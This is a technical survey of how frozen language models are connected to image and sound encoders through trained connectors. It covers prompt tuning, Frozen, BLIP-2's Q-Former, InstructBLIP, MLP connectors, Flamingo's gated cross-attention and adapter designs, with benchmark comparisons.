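# Frozen language models with trained connectors for images, sound and other inputs: what is learned, what is kept, and how well it transfers

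## How a language model trained on text is given images or sound

A large language model is trained on text and, in its original form, accepts only text. Engineers can get a frozen model, one whose weights (the numbers set by training) no longer change, to answer questions about a photograph or a recording. They use a second network to turn the image or sound into vectors (lists of numbers), and they train a small module, the connector, to convert those vectors into ones the language model can take in. DeepMind researchers built an early system of this kind, called Frozen, in 2021. Many current vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, still go through a stage of training in which only the connector changes.

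### From words to vectors

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same procedure can answer questions because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

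A neural network computes with vectors, so the language model first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. It looks this up in an embedding matrix, which has one row per token. In the language model that Frozen uses, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, typically 12 to 96 or more according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding. Each component of each block takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. One component, attention, carries information between positions. It forms a query vector for each position and takes its dot product with a key vector from that position and from every earlier one. It rescales these scores, converts them into weights that sum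 to one, and uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. The other main component, a feedforward network, works on each position separately. After the last block, an output matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

So the model handles words only at its input and output. In between, every block takes in and puts out vectors of the same width, and no step checks whether a vector came from the embedding matrix. The 32,000 embeddings are isolated points in a continuous space, and the same arithmetic works for any other point. A vector that takes the place of an embedding but matches no word is called a soft token. Soft tokens aren't guaranteed to produce sensible output, so useful ones have to be found.

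In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a block of vectors P before the embedded text X, ran a frozen T5 model (a Google language model) on the joined sequence [P;X], and updated only P by gradient descent. They called this prompt tuning, and used it only with text. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, learning 100 vectors (about 410,000 numbers) for the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, worked as well as tuning every weight. With smaller T5 models, prompt tuning did worse than tuning every weight.

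Soft tokens, the vectors learned at the input, could not reliably override T5's original training, in which it filled gaps in text and its outputs always began with a special marker. With the unmodified models, only two of the five sizes worked well, and on many tasks the mid-sized ones never produced a valid answer. For their main results, Lester and colleagues trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation before freezing it. Soft tokens seem to be good at steering a frozen model toward something it can already do, and much worse at getting it to produce a new kind of output.

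### The general form

Prompt tuning produces one P per task, the same for every example. A connector computes a fresh P from each image. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write down the common recipe, which has four steps:

1. A pretrained encoder turns the input into feature vectors v = (v₁, …, vₘ). A typical image encoder cuts the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and returns one vector for each, so a 224-by-224 image gives 196. An audio encoder can do the same for short stretches of time.
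2. The connector C maps the features to soft tokens, P = C(v), each as wide as a word embedding.
3. The embedding matrix turns the accompanying text, such as a question, into embeddings T.
4. The frozen language model processes the joined sequence [P;T] and predicts text from it.

Because P comes first and attention looks backward, every text position can draw on the image at every layer.

The connector can be very plain. Suppose the encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers and the language model's have 4,096. A linear connector is then a single matrix with 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights, about 4.2 million, or 0.06% of a 7-billion-parameter model. The same matrix serves every patch, so the count does not grow with the image. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, give the example of MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained nothing but a linear layer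 and needed four A100 GPUs for about ten hours in the main round. (That layer did sit on top of a Q-Former, a bigger connector that another team had already trained.)

The training data are usually images with captions. Write φ for the connector's weights, θ for the frozen weights of the language model, and y₁, …, y_L for the tokens of the caption. The loss is

L(φ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | C_φ(v), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

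This is the ordinary next-token loss with the image added to the context. It is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the real caption. When the text includes an instruction, such as a request to describe the picture, Krojer and colleagues leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum.

Training requires the gradient of L with respect to φ, which the chain rule splits into two factors: ∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂P)(∂P/∂φ). The first, ∂L/∂P, measures how the loss changes when the soft tokens change slightly. Computing it means working backward from the output through every block of the language model to the input, treating the frozen weights as constants. The second, ∂P/∂φ, involves only the connector. The optimizer then updates φ and leaves θ unchanged.

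The frozen language model still has to run forward and backward on every batch, because the connector's whole training signal passes through it. Freezing it mostly saves memory, since engineers don't need to store the optimizer's running statistics for billions of weights.

### Frozen, the 2021 system

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) started with a 7-billion-parameter transformer with 32 blocks, trained on public web text. Their encoder, NF-ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which processes a picture with small learned filters. It returns one vector for the whole image. A linear map expands that vector to 8,192 numbers, which are split into two soft tokens of 4,096 each. Two soft tokens worked better than one or four. The team trained for roughly one pass through Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million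 captioned images, which took about 12 hours.

Frozen follows the recipe above, except that its image encoder was trained from scratch. Everything the system learned about vision therefore came from captions, using gradients passed back through a language model that had been trained only on text.

Training used single image-caption pairs, but at test time a user can put several images anywhere among the words. That allows few-shot use, where the prompt holds a few worked examples and no weights change, as well as zero-shot use with no examples at all. The captions also have a handy property: their compilers replaced proper names with general words such as "person". When the system, shown a photograph of an airplane and asked who invented it, answers with the Wright brothers, the name must have come from the text training. (This is a hand-picked sample, and the team says such samples took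 about five tries.)

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe their method as image-conditional prefix tuning, a close relative of prompt tuning. If every image is the same black square, P becomes a constant and Frozen turns into prompt tuning. They used this as a control, called a blind baseline, training the same system with all images blacked out to see how much it could still guess from the questions and general knowledge. A score on image questions is hard to interpret without this baseline. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% zero-shot and the blind version scored 26.2%, nearly nine-tenths as much.

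How the experimenter withholds the images also matters. Withholding them only at test time gives the system an input it never met in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. On one naming task with two possible answers, Frozen scored 1% when tested this way, while random guessing between the two names would have scored 50%, so beating that 1% baseline shows very little.

### What "frozen" can cover

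Developers can train or freeze each of four parts of such a system: the encoder, the connector, any new parts they insert inside the language model, and the language model's own weights.

Some inserted parts are adapters, which are small trained layers between the existing ones. Others are cross-attention layers, which let text positions send queries directly to the image features at chosen depths of the model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) presents these as the main alternative to soft tokens. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds to existing layers instead of inserting new ones. It keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021). For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A have 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so the model's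 behavior is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, so that the model runs as fast as before, and can later subtract BA to recover W₀. Adapters can't be merged into the weights this way, and in a test on a small GPT-2 model with short inputs they slowed each run by 20 to 30%.

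LoRA also differs from soft tokens in having trainable weights at every depth, whereas gradients must pass back through the whole model to reach soft tokens. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, links this long backward path to soft tokens' sensitivity to placement. The researchers added one to three learned tokens to a frozen 8-billion-parameter vision-language model for object detection. Tokens between the image and the text averaged 10.0 points, compared with 8.4 for tokens at the very front, which cannot attend to the image because it comes after them. These were single runs, and changing the random seed moved scores by 20 to 28%, so the gap is only suggestive.

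Recent papers use "frozen" for quite different arrangements. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the connector alone first, then every part of the model. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, describes the usual schedule as training the connector alone, then the connector and language model together. *OliveGemma* (2026) describes a food-recognition model in which the connector is frozen instead.

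| System | Encoder | Connector | Inserted in the language model | Language model's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, by Tsimpoukelli and colleagues | trained from scratch | trained | nothing | frozen |
| Nine test models of Krojer and colleagues | frozen | trained | nothing | frozen |
| *LFM2 Technical Report*, stage 1 | frozen | trained | nothing | frozen |
| *LFM2 Technical Report*, stage 2 | trained | trained | nothing | trained |
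| *OliveGemma* | frozen for 1,500 steps, then tuned | frozen | LoRA | frozen |

Parameter counts also need careful reading. *OliveGemma* reports 23.75 million trainable parameters, 0.78% of the model, but this figure counts only the LoRA matrices, and the encoder's weights also change after step 1,500. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes published comparisons of frozen and trained encoders as mixed. Its own model, which produces search vectors rather than text, gained a great deal from training the encoder.

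Strict freezing, with nothing inserted into the model, is the only arrangement that always guarantees exactly the same computation as before on text without soft tokens. With LoRA, the guarantee holds only while the update is switched off. Neither arrangement guarantees anything about the model's behavior once the prompt includes an image.

### Text output in place of task heads

Before systems like Frozen, the standard way to reuse a pretrained network was to attach a task-specific head. For a task with 1,000 possible answers, the head is an output layer that produces 1,000 scores, and developers train it on labeled examples of that task. Each new task needs a new head, and a head cannot give an answer outside its list. Frozen instead uses the language model's own output matrix, which covers the whole vocabulary, so it can generate a class label as a short piece of text. The prompt determines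 whether the system captions, classifies or answers questions. Lester and colleagues handled their text tasks the same way.

Free text is harder to grade. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues gave their system no list of permitted answers and compared its output with the reference answer after light normalization, so a correct paraphrase could be marked wrong. Specialized systems are also still better at some tasks. Vision-language models can write the coordinates of objects as text, but *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* finds that dedicated detectors are still far more accurate at detecting objects.

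A connector that lowers the captioning loss leaves three questions open. The first is what it has learned. The loss rewards any P that makes the right caption likely, whether P carries a detailed account of the picture or a rough gist plus a push toward caption-like sentences. How much the connector has to learn depends on what the two pretrained networks already supply. Krojer and colleagues mention two hypotheses about this: that transformers trained on text can process almost any kind of input, and that vision and language networks arrive at similar representations independently. The second question is what the language model keeps, in particular whether its knowledge and reasoning stay usable when part of the input is no longer words. The third is how well the result transfers to tasks other than captioning, to a different language model, and to inputs other than images.

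## The Q-Former: compressing an image into a few learned queries

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues at Salesforce Research, 2023) introduced the Q-Former, short for Querying Transformer, to connect a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model. The Q-Former produces 32 soft tokens per image, whatever the resolution, compared with two in Frozen and 196 or more from a linear connector on a typical patch encoder. Its training has two stages, and the longer one doesn't involve the language model.

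### The architecture

The Q-Former starts from 32 learned vectors of 768 numbers each, called queries. Like the vectors in prompt tuning, they are weights of the model and start out the same for every image. They pick up information about a particular image on their way through a 12-block transformer, which works as follows:

1. In every block, self-attention lets the queries read from one another, and from text if there is any.
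2. In every other block, cross-attention lets the queries read from the image features.
3. A feedforward network then processes each query separately.

Cross-attention uses the same arithmetic as ordinary attention, but takes its keys and values from a different sequence. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026), which applies the Q-Former to recommendation systems, gives the formula as

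Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q comes from the queries, K and V come from the image features, and d is the width of a key. With 32 queries and 257 image features, QKᵀ is a 32 × 257 table of scores, and the result is 32 weighted averages of the vectors in V. Adding image features makes each row of the table longer but doesn't add rows, so the output always has 32 vectors.

The Q-Former also has a text branch that can encode or generate captions. This branch shares its self-attention layers with the queries but has no cross-attention, so it can get information about the image only from the queries. Most of the first training stage relies on this restriction.

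Li and colleagues initialized the Q-Former from BERT-base, a Google text model from 2018, and gave the new cross-attention layers random weights. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters in total. In the second stage, the number of trainable parameters falls to between 103 and 108 million, presumably because the text branch's own layers are no longer used.

CLIP's ViT-L/14, one of the two encoders used, cuts a 224-by-224 image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, and adds one summary vector. Its output is therefore 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 263,168 numbers in total. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or 24,576 in total, about an eleventh as many. A linear layer then widens each vector to match the language model's embeddings. For a model of width 4,096 this produces 131,072 numbers, but they hold no more information than the 24,576 they were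 computed from, because a linear map can't add any.

This count is only a rough guide to how much information the Q-Former loses, because the features of neighboring patches overlap a lot. Which information the Q-Former keeps depends on its training.

### Stage one: three losses and three masks

In stage one, Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former for 250,000 steps on 129 million captioned images, mostly from the web, with the encoder frozen and no language model attached. For each web image, a captioning model wrote ten captions, CLIP ranked these and the original by how well they fit the image, and the team kept the top two.

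Training minimizes three losses at once, using the same weights but a different attention mask for each. The mask determines which positions each position can read from. In all three, only the queries can read the image features.

| Loss | Queries read from | Text reads from | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | queries | text | placing an image closer to its own caption than to others |
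| Caption generation | queries | queries and earlier text | predicting each word of the caption |
| Matching | queries and text | queries and text | telling a true caption from a false one |

**Contrastive loss.** Let zᵢ be the output of query i, and t the text branch's output at a special token that summarizes the caption. The similarity of image I and caption T is that of the best-matching query, s(I,T) = maxᵢ zᵢ·t. In its standard form, the loss from image to text is

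−log [ exp(s(I,T)/τ) / Σ_T′ exp(s(I,T′)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a scaling constant. A mirror-image term compares one caption with all the images. If the queries could read the caption, they could copy it and get a perfect match without using the image. The mask prevents this by separating queries and text completely. At least one query then has to extract something from the image features that singles out the right caption in a batch of 1,680 or 2,320 pairs. One such query is enough, though, because the similarity takes only the maximum.

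**Caption generation.** This objective uses the next-token loss from the previous section, with the Q-Former's own text branch in place of the language model. Each text position can attend to all the queries and the earlier words, but the queries can't attend to the text. The text branch has no direct access to the image, so the image can help predict a word like "red" only if the queries have encoded the color.

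The matching loss trains the Q-Former to predict whether a caption fits an image. The queries and caption tokens can all attend to one another, because the model doesn't have to predict the caption itself. A two-way linear classifier scores each query's output, and the average of the 32 scores is the prediction. Li and colleagues chose hard negatives, meaning false captions that are difficult to tell from the true one, so the gist of the image often isn't enough. Since the queries can attend to the caption before they attend to the image, this loss also trains them to extract different information for different captions.

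There is little evidence about how much each loss contributes. Li and colleagues tested leaving out the caption-generation loss while fine-tuning for image-text retrieval, a task that doesn't use a language model. The share of images for which the right caption came first fell slightly, from 85.4% to 84.5%, and the share of captions for which the right image came first fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

### Stage two: training through the frozen language model

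Stage two followed the general recipe. Li and colleagues placed the 32 widened vectors in front of the text embeddings as soft tokens and trained the Q-Former and the linear layer for another 80,000 steps.

The exact loss depends on the type of language model. OPT, from Meta, is decoder-only, like the models described so far, so it predicts the whole caption after the soft tokens. FlanT5, from Google, has an encoder that reads the input in both directions and a decoder that writes the output. For FlanT5, the team split each caption in two. With "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa", for example, the encoder might receive the soft tokens and "a brown dog", and the decoder would have to produce "asleep on a red sofa".

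For the largest model, stage one took less than six days and stage two less than three, on a single machine with 16 A100 GPUs. Choraria, Basu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* that the result of stage one can serve many language models. Developers have to repeat only stage two when they switch to a new language model.

### Skipping stage one

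Li and colleagues also tried skipping stage one and starting with stage two. Zero-shot accuracy on questions about images was much lower with both OPT and FlanT5. With OPT, it also fell during training, which they call "catastrophic forgetting".

The phrase normally means that new training overwrites what a network learned before, and the paper's introduction uses it that way, as a reason to freeze the pretrained models. It can't mean that in the ablation, because OPT was frozen there too, and only the Q-Former and the linear layer changed. Instead, the combined system became worse at answering questions while it trained on captions.

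A plausible explanation is that soft tokens can lower the captioning loss just by pushing the language model toward caption-like wording, whatever the image shows. A Q-Former with untrained cross-attention might learn this first because it is easier than learning to extract information from the image. The more strongly its soft tokens push toward captions, the worse OPT would respond to a question placed after them. FlanT5 might be less affected because it was trained to follow instructions. A blind baseline like the one for Frozen could test this conjecture. If it is right, a system trained on blacked-out images should decline in a similar way.

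The ablation doesn't show that stage one is indispensable, because stage one adds both 250,000 training steps and three losses, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The Perceiver Resampler in *Flamingo* (2022), a similar set of learned queries with 64 outputs, learns only through the language model's loss. That took much more training data, which Li and colleagues put at billions of image-text pairs. Salesforce itself later dropped stage one in *BLIP-3* (Xue, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which describes both the Q-Former and its three losses as obstacles to larger-scale training and replaces them with a resampler and the ordinary next-token loss. However, *BLIP-3* also trains the language model and uses about 100 billion tokens in the first phase alone. Stage one looks most useful when data are limited and the language model has to stay frozen.

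Choraria and colleagues suggest another reason why stage two is hard on its own. Because the Q-Former starts out as BERT, its outputs represent the meaning of a text, while a language model's input embeddings represent individual words. To test this, they ran the same Wikipedia passages through a BERT-initialized Q-Former and through FlanT5, then fitted linear maps from the Q-Former's outputs to FlanT5's input embeddings and to its encoder outputs. The map to the encoder outputs had the lower error.

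They then sent the Q-Former's outputs directly to the decoder, and also gave the Q-Former the encoded prompt. Without any stage one, accuracy on VQAv2 after training on that task rose from 57.7% to 63.3%. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, and the language model had only about 240 million parameters. But the result suggests that stage one partly makes up for an awkward point of entry into the language model. *DeepInsert* (2025) also sends a Q-Former's outputs directly to the decoder, using the same small FlanT5.

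### Letting the question into the Q-Former

When BLIP-2 is used zero-shot, the Q-Former doesn't receive the question, so it produces the same 32 vectors for an image whether the user asks about the weather or the number on a bus. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) changed this by giving the instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the language model. The instruction's tokens join the queries in the self-attention layers, so the queries can take in information from the question before they attend to the image. Li and colleagues had done the same when they fine-tuned BLIP-2 for question answering, and the matching loss had already trained the queries to attend to text.

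Dai and colleagues started from BLIP-2 and trained only the Q-Former, on 13 datasets rewritten as instructions. To measure the effect of the change, they repeated the training without the instruction in the Q-Former. These are the scores on datasets kept out of training:

| Dataset | FlanT5-XL, with instruction | without | Vicuna-7B, with instruction | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (scenes) | 48.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
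| ScienceQA (school science) | 70.4 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| IconQA (diagrams) | 50.0 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 41.2 |
| VizWiz (photos by blind people) | 32.7 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
| iVQA (video) | 53.1 | 47.5 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

Every score fell, by between 1.0 and 15.4 points. The largest drop was on video, where the system processes four frames separately and passes on 4 × 32 = 128 soft tokens. The system's drawback is that it must rerun the Q-Former for every new question, whereas BLIP-2 can store one set of soft tokens per image.

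Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Visual-Language Alignment of the Q-Former for Visual Reasoning Tasks*, studied which parts of InstructBLIP's Q-Former matter when it adapts to a new task. Fine-tuning the Q-Former with LoRA, which used under 2% of the trainable parameters, worked about as well as training all of it. They then used AdaLoRA, a variant that assigns a limited number of trainable dimensions to the layers where they help most. Most of these dimensions went to self-attention on IconQA, but they were spread more evenly on ScienceQA.

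Kim and colleagues attribute this to the queries receiving information from the question through self-attention. Their captioning test on Flickr30k doesn't fit that explanation very well. The instruction there is always the same, so the queries have no changing question to adapt to, yet self-attention again got the largest share. Self-attention also lets the queries interact with one another, which may matter as much. All their results come from single runs.

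*Prompt-Aware Adapter* (Zhang, Fan and Yang, 2024) also criticizes InstructBLIP's way of using the question. It objects that cross-attention weights always sum to one, so when words attend to the image, even "the" must give weight to some part of it. This applies less directly to InstructBLIP, where words influence the queries but don't attend to the image themselves. *Prompt-Aware Adapter* instead normalizes over all pairs of words and patches together, so an irrelevant word can get almost no weight. Compared with a connector that ignores the question, it improved performance on counting questions by 18.4% and on position questions by 9.5% on COCO-QA, a set of questions about photographs. This supports using the question to select visual content, but it doesn't test compression, because the connector keeps one vector per patch.

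### What the bottleneck discards

Li and colleagues describe the Q-Former as an information bottleneck that passes on the most useful information "while removing irrelevant visual information". In stage one, the captions determine what is relevant. A caption such as "people eating at a restaurant" leaves out how many cups are on the table, who sits on the left and what the menu says. The main objection to the Q-Former is that none of the three losses penalizes the queries for dropping such details for that image, and a frozen language model can't recover them once they are dropped.

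In *DeCo*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the problem double abstraction, meaning that the Q-Former first reduces the patches to a few concepts and the language model then has to extract what it needs from those concepts. They traced which patches influenced each query and each generated word. In one example, the picture shows several remote controls and the caption describes one with purple and red buttons. Several of the 64 queries in that test drew on nearly the same patches, none preserved the colored buttons, and the generated words were linked to the wrong region. With a linear connector, the words were linked to the right remote.

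They also compared connectors in one system, with the same encoder, data and language model. With both connectors producing 144 tokens, the Q-Former scored 15.1% on RefCOCO, where the system has to give an object's coordinates, and plain averaging of neighboring patches scored 43.4%. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the Q-Former scored 50.7% and averaging scored 56.2%. So at an equal number of tokens, the learned queries lost more information than averaging did. VizWiz was an exception, with the Q-Former slightly ahead.

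*Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar weakness in a resampler. With 256 tokens, the resampler scored 73.3 out of 200 on questions about position, while a linear connector with as many tokens scored 140.0. The resampler scored 75.0 with 144 tokens, so the extra queries didn't help.

These are bad results for learned queries, but training on captions is probably not the main cause. Both teams followed the captioning stage with a second round of training that included RefCOCO, and the connector kept learning in that round. The queries still conveyed positions poorly, even though this second round included tasks that required them.

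The structure of the connector is a more likely cause. A linear connector produces one vector per patch, in order, so a vector's place in the sequence indicates its location in the image. Averaging neighboring vectors preserves this. A learned query has no fixed location, so its output vector has to encode any information about position along with everything else.

An experiment in *NVLM* (2024) also suggests that the problem lies in the connector's structure. The researchers tried to make a Flamingo model with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model memorize 30,000 scanned documents with their text. With the resampler, the training loss stayed around 0.4 even after many passes through the data. Without it, the loss fell to 0 in the same number of steps. Memorizing doesn't require generalization, and the training target was the document text itself, so captions can't explain the failure. The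 researchers suspect that the resampler shuffles the spatial order of the patches.

The best defense of the Q-Former is that Yao and colleagues trained theirs on far less data than BLIP-2 used. Their two-layer version, initialized from BLIP-2's weights, was trained on 558,000 captioned images and 665,000 instruction examples, compared with BLIP-2's 129 million images. They acknowledge that their method's advantage applies when training resources are limited and, citing an earlier study called MM1, write that the connector's design tends not to matter much when resources are ample. They also expect averaging to do worse than learned queries under very heavy compression, because it blurs each region regardless of content. Their results therefore show that learned queries are harder to train, but not that a fully trained Q-Former has to lose information about position.

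The number of image tokens affects counting and the reading of small text, whatever the connector. *ResVision* (2026) reports that counting gets worse when there are more objects than image tokens. That study used the encoder from Qwen3.8, which has no Q-Former and instead merges each two-by-two group of patches. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document reader, also without a Q-Former, that improved most on tiny text when it received more image tokens per page, even though the extra tokens carried no new detail. Rendering the pages more sharply added only 0.3 points on that test. By this measure, the Q-Former's 32 tokens are very few for a page of print, however well its queries are trained.

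For datasets that involve text in images, Dai and colleagues added the output of a separate text-recognition program to InstructBLIP's instructions, so its scores on those datasets don't show that its Q-Former can convey small text.

Developers have mostly responded by using more tokens. Xue and colleagues kept learned queries in BLIP-3 but split large images into up to 12 tiles and compressed each tile separately. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) explains that the Idefics team replaced its 64-token resampler to improve text reading. The new method merges neighboring patches and uses 169 tokens per tile.

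Adding queries brings diminishing gains. In *Query-based Cross-Modal Projector Bolstering Mamba Multimodal LLM* (2026), going from 128 to 256 queries improved every benchmark substantially, while going to 512 and 729 added less. *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) trains with only the first m queries at each step, varying m between steps, so users of the finished model can choose how many tokens to use for an image.

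Detail also disappears for reasons other than compression. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measured several connectors and found that 40 to 60% of an image's nearest neighbors changed between the connector's input and its output. The loss of information in individual patches helped explain wrong answers to detailed questions.

### Learned queries in 2026

The bottleneck is an advantage in some recent uses. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) trains four queries to read camera movement from the frozen features of Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder. This tests what the features contain, because if so small a module can recover the movement, the information must already be in them. It also illustrates that queries can extract information other than caption content when the loss requires it.

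A small number of queries can be an advantage in search, where the system needs a compact summary of an image or a text. *SLQ* (2026) attaches the same learned queries to images and texts in a frozen multimodal model. In tests with 1 to 32 queries, 32 did worse than smaller numbers, which the researchers attribute to redundancy and overfitting.

*Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* uses two Q-Formers in a recommendation system without images. One compresses embeddings from a larger language model, the other compresses numerical features, and both pass soft tokens to a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

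## Simpler and deeper connectors, and how they compare

Other connectors range from a single matrix in front of the language model to trained layers at many depths inside it. The deeper designs give the image more ways to influence the text, but they add trained weights, sometimes billions of them. The designs are hard to compare because published systems usually differ in the number of image tokens and the training data as well as the connector.

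### Connectors in front of the model

A linear connector multiplies every patch vector by the same matrix. Many later systems, including the widely copied LLaVA-1.5, use a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) instead, which has two matrices with a nonlinear function g between them:

pᵢ = W₂ g(W₁vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the feature vector of patch i and pᵢ is its soft token. If vᵢ has 1,024 numbers and both layers output 4,096 numbers, the MLP has 21 million weights, five times as many as the linear version. An encoder with 14-pixel patches turns a 336 × 336 image into 24 × 24 = 576 vectors, so the language model receives 576 soft tokens, 18 times as many as in BLIP-2. Neither connector moves information between patches, so any comparison between regions has to happen in the encoder or the language model.

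Pixel-unshuffle, which the InternVL models use, cuts the number of tokens to a quarter. It joins the vectors of each two-by-two group of patches end to end and applies an MLP to the result. The joining itself loses no information, and each token still corresponds to a fixed region of the image.

Ebrahimi, Arık and colleagues (2024), in *CROME*, describe a small adapter that also sits in front of the frozen model, although the word usually refers to layers inside it. They start from InstructBLIP's Q-Former and pass both its outputs and the projected patch vectors through a narrow layer:

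x + (SiLU(xW_d) ⊗ xW_g)W_u

W_d and W_g reduce the vector x to a smaller width, W_u restores the width, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The symbol ⊗ means element-by-element multiplication, which lets one half of the computation suppress parts of the other. Each of the two kinds of input has its own W_d and W_g, but both use the same W_u.

The adapter has about 5 million weights, and the team trains only these when adapting the system to a new task. On school science questions with images, this training raised accuracy from 61.2% to 93.2%. A version without the adapter, which had also seen less instruction data, reached 84.4% after fine-tuning.

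### Flamingo: cross-attention between frozen blocks

In all these designs, the language model's own attention layers process the image vectors together with the words. DeepMind's *Flamingo* instead leaves the text sequence unchanged. A frozen encoder and a resampler reduce each image or video to 64 vectors, and new cross-attention layers between the language model's frozen blocks let the text draw on these vectors. Each cross-attention layer is followed by a feedforward layer.

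Each new layer f changes the residual stream h as follows:

h ← h + tanh(α) f(h, V)

V stands for the visual vectors, and α is a single learned number per layer that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, each new layer adds nothing at first, so every frozen block receives the same input as in the original model, and the predictions are the same whatever the image shows. Without the gate, layers with random weights would add noise at every depth from the first training step.

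The gate can still open because the slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so the gradient of the loss with respect to α at the start is (∂L/∂h)·f(h, V), which is generally not zero. The gradient for the weights inside f contains the factor tanh(α), so it starts at zero. The first update therefore changes only the gates, and the new layers and the resampler begin to learn once the gates are nonzero. LoRA initializes one matrix to zero for the same purpose.

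Each text position can attend directly only to the most recent image before it. Information about earlier images reaches it through the language model's ordinary attention. Training sequences contained at most five images, but the finished model still benefited from prompts with 32.

The team tested the design by changing one part at a time in the smallest Flamingo, which has about 3 billion parameters, including 1.4 billion in its language model. They evaluated each version on five benchmarks, with four worked examples in the prompt. The overall score is the average of the five results, each expressed as a percentage of the best published result.

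| Change | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| No tanh gate | 66.5 |
| MLP in place of the resampler | 66.6 |
| Ordinary transformer in place of the resampler | 66.7 |
| New layers at every second block | 68.2 |
| New layers at every fourth block | 68.8 |
| One new layer in the middle | 59.8 |
| New layers stacked on top of the frozen model | 63.1 |

Training was also less stable without the gate. The resampler's lead of about four points seems to conflict with the poor results for learned queries in DeCo and Honeybee, but the benchmarks differ. Flamingo's tests didn't require giving coordinates or reading small text. On questions about still images, the MLP did about as well as the resampler (42.2 against 42.1 on one set and 54.7 against 55.8 on the other). It trailed mainly on captions, scoring 78.6 against 86.5 for images and 44.7 against 53.4 for video.

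Adding layers at every fourth block scored slightly better than adding them at every second, so differences of half a point are probably noise. A training step took 1.02 seconds with new layers at every fourth block, 1.24 at every second and 1.74 at every block. The team used every fourth block for its 9-billion-parameter model and every seventh for its largest, which has 80 billion parameters.

These new layers have at least 1.2 billion parameters in total, nearly as many as the frozen language model, since keeping only one of them reduced the whole system from 3.2 to 2.0 billion.

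### Adapters and extra blocks

Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021), in *MAGMA*, combined soft tokens with adapters inside the model. They followed the design of Frozen but used an encoder from CLIP, which gave 144 soft tokens, and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Their adapters take the vector h and return

h + λW_up ReLU(W_down h)

W_down shrinks the vector, to an eighth of its width in the final model, and W_up restores it. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and λ is either 1 or a learned scale. The adapters change how the frozen model processes the soft tokens and words already in its sequence, but unlike Flamingo's new layers, they don't receive the image features directly.

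The adapters helped only slightly. Eichenberg and colleagues compared seven configurations on four sets of questions about images, with zero to four examples in the prompt. The average score was 20.4 without adapters and between 20.0 and 22.6 with them. The two best configurations had adapters after both the attention and the feedforward layers.

The gains were also uneven. In one configuration with adapters at both places, four-shot accuracy on OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, rose from 16.5% to 23.4%. On GQA, which tests spatial relations and comparisons, it fell from 26.9% to 24.5%. The adapters may have made GPT-J's knowledge easier to use when the input contains soft tokens, without improving what it could learn about the layout of the image.

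Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *IAA*, went further and inserted entire transformer blocks into Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each new block follows a frozen one and starts as a copy of it:

X_out = φ_new(φ_frozen(X_in))

The standard version adds eight such blocks to the model's original 32. Wang and colleagues also trained separate copies of the embedding and output matrices for prompts with images. A prompt without images skips all the new parts and runs through the original Llama 3. Answers about images took 0.124 seconds on average, compared with 0.103 for a system with only an MLP connector.

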